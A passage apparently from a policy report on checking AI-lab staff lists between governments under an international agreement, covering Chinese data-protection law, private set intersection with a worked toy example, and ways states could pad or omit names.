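### The Chinese rule on anonymised information

A coded list is more likely to count as personal information under China's definition. The PIPL excludes anonymised information, but only if it cannot identify a specific person and nobody can restore it. *De-identified* information, which identifies nobody without additional information, is still personal information. Under the law's text, this does not depend on whether a particular recipient could decode it.

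On a literal reading, the 440 unopened codes from the Beijing developer would therefore remain personal information as long as the developer held the random numbers. Destroying those numbers would make the case for anonymity much stronger, as it would in Europe. Chinese regulators could adopt an approach like the one in *EDPS v SRB*, but a developer could not rely on that.

Even full anonymisation would remove only the privacy objection, because the Data Security Law can also restrict headcounts.

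### Comparing two lists in encrypted form

*Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It could help account for researchers who change employers. Suppose 30 people leave the San Francisco developer, and the United States wants to know whether any have joined the Paris developer. Washington doesn't want to disclose the 30 names to Paris, which doesn't want to disclose its own list of 500.

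Exchanging plain hashes, without the random numbers used for the sealed list, would make matches easy to find but would also make the names easy to guess. The same name and birth date always produce the same hash, so an intelligence service could hash likely combinations and compare the results with the list. Suppose it had 100,000 candidate names and tried every birth date over 50 years, about 18,000 dates. That makes about 1.8 billion combinations, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of simple hashes in a second. The service could identify almost every listed researcher whose name was among its candidates.

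Adding a different random number to each entry would stop the guessing, but it would also stop the matching, because the same researcher would have different codes on the two lists. The Diffie-Hellman version of private set intersection solves this with secret exponents. It works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a format, such as passport spelling plus birth date, and hash each identifier to a number in a shared mathematical system.
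2. The United States raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a*. France raises each of its numbers to a different secret power *b*. This *blinds* the numbers, so neither side can read what the other sends.
3. They exchange the blinded numbers.
4. Each side raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power. A researcher whose hash is *h* becomes (*h*^*a*)^*b* on one list and (*h*^*b*)^*a* on the other. Both equal *h*^(*ab*).
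5. France returns the 30 American numbers after blinding them a second time, and the United States compares them with the French numbers it has just blinded again. Equal numbers indicate the same person.

A toy example uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose Marie Durand's identifier hashes to 3, the American secret is 4 and the French secret is 7. The United States computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. France computes 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves 2. They exchange these remainders, then France raises 12 to the seventh power and the United States raises 2 to the fourth. Both get a remainder of 16, so the entries match. A different French researcher, whose identifier hashes to 4, would produce 2 and not match Durand.

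With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret exponents by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover the exponents on today's computers. The United States could still guess that Durand was on the French list and compute her hash, but it could not turn that hash into a French code without France's exponent. A future quantum computer could break this version, so both sides should delete the blinded numbers after each comparison.

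### What does a match reveal?

Washington learns from a match that a particular former employee of the San Francisco developer now works on frontier AI in Paris. That is personal data, and France has deliberately made it available to a foreign government, so the encrypted exchange needs a legal basis and a transfer ground, at least for the people who match. The exchange also breaks the rule that the inspectorate's names should not help governments find out who is listed.

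France can reduce the disclosure by shuffling the 30 American numbers before returning them. The United States would then learn that four of the 30 had moved to Paris, but not which four. If every party did the same and only 18 of the 30 appeared on any list, the inspectorate would know that 12 people were unaccounted for. Some would have retired or changed fields, and others might have joined a covert project. France would have a good argument that such a count was anonymous, unless the group was very small.

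Under Chinese law, the blinded list would probably still be de-identified personal information as long as the Beijing developer kept its secret exponent, so exporting it would still need permission. A count of matches would raise fewer privacy concerns than a list of them. American law would barely restrict the comparison, apart from the Privacy Act's limits on federal agencies.

The check would require little computation. One blinding operation takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a 500-name list takes a fraction of a second. Even 30 million records would take only about 50 minutes per round of blinding on one processor core and fill about one gigabyte. Google has used a similar protocol to measure how many people who saw an advertisement later bought something. When its engineers described the system in 2019, they used the amount of data sent, rather than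 the computation, as the main measure of efficiency.

Checking the software and the data would take more work. Each government would want to inspect the other's code, and officials would have to standardise names before hashing them. "Müller" and "Mueller" produce unrelated hashes, so a spelling difference that a human inspector would notice at once would make a researcher appear to be missing.

A shared computer might be easier to trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that the parties would check together and use for confidential computations about AI systems. If governments built one for that purpose, they could also use it to compare staff lists and release only the result. Its software could match different spellings of a name, which comparing hashes cannot do. But every country except the host would need permission to send its names there.

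### False and missing names

Encryption protects the lists but does not ensure that they are accurate. The United States could add to its list 10,000 names of people its intelligence services were interested in, and the ordinary version would reveal which of them worked in Paris. Even the count-only version would expose a researcher if the United States submitted only that person's name. The agreement would therefore need to limit the size of each query and require every name to come from a list the United States had already sealed. Inspectors could open a few of the sealed entries to check them.

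France could cheat in the opposite direction by listing researchers who had in fact gone to a covert laboratory. Their names would match, and they would appear to be accounted for. Inspectors could catch this by opening a sample of the French list and looking for those people on the payroll, so private set intersection works best alongside sealed lists and on-site checks.

Leaving names out is simpler. If a researcher moved from San Francisco to an undeclared French project, the comparison would give the same result as if that person had retired. A graduate hired straight into the project would never have been on any list, so the comparison would not even show that someone was missing.
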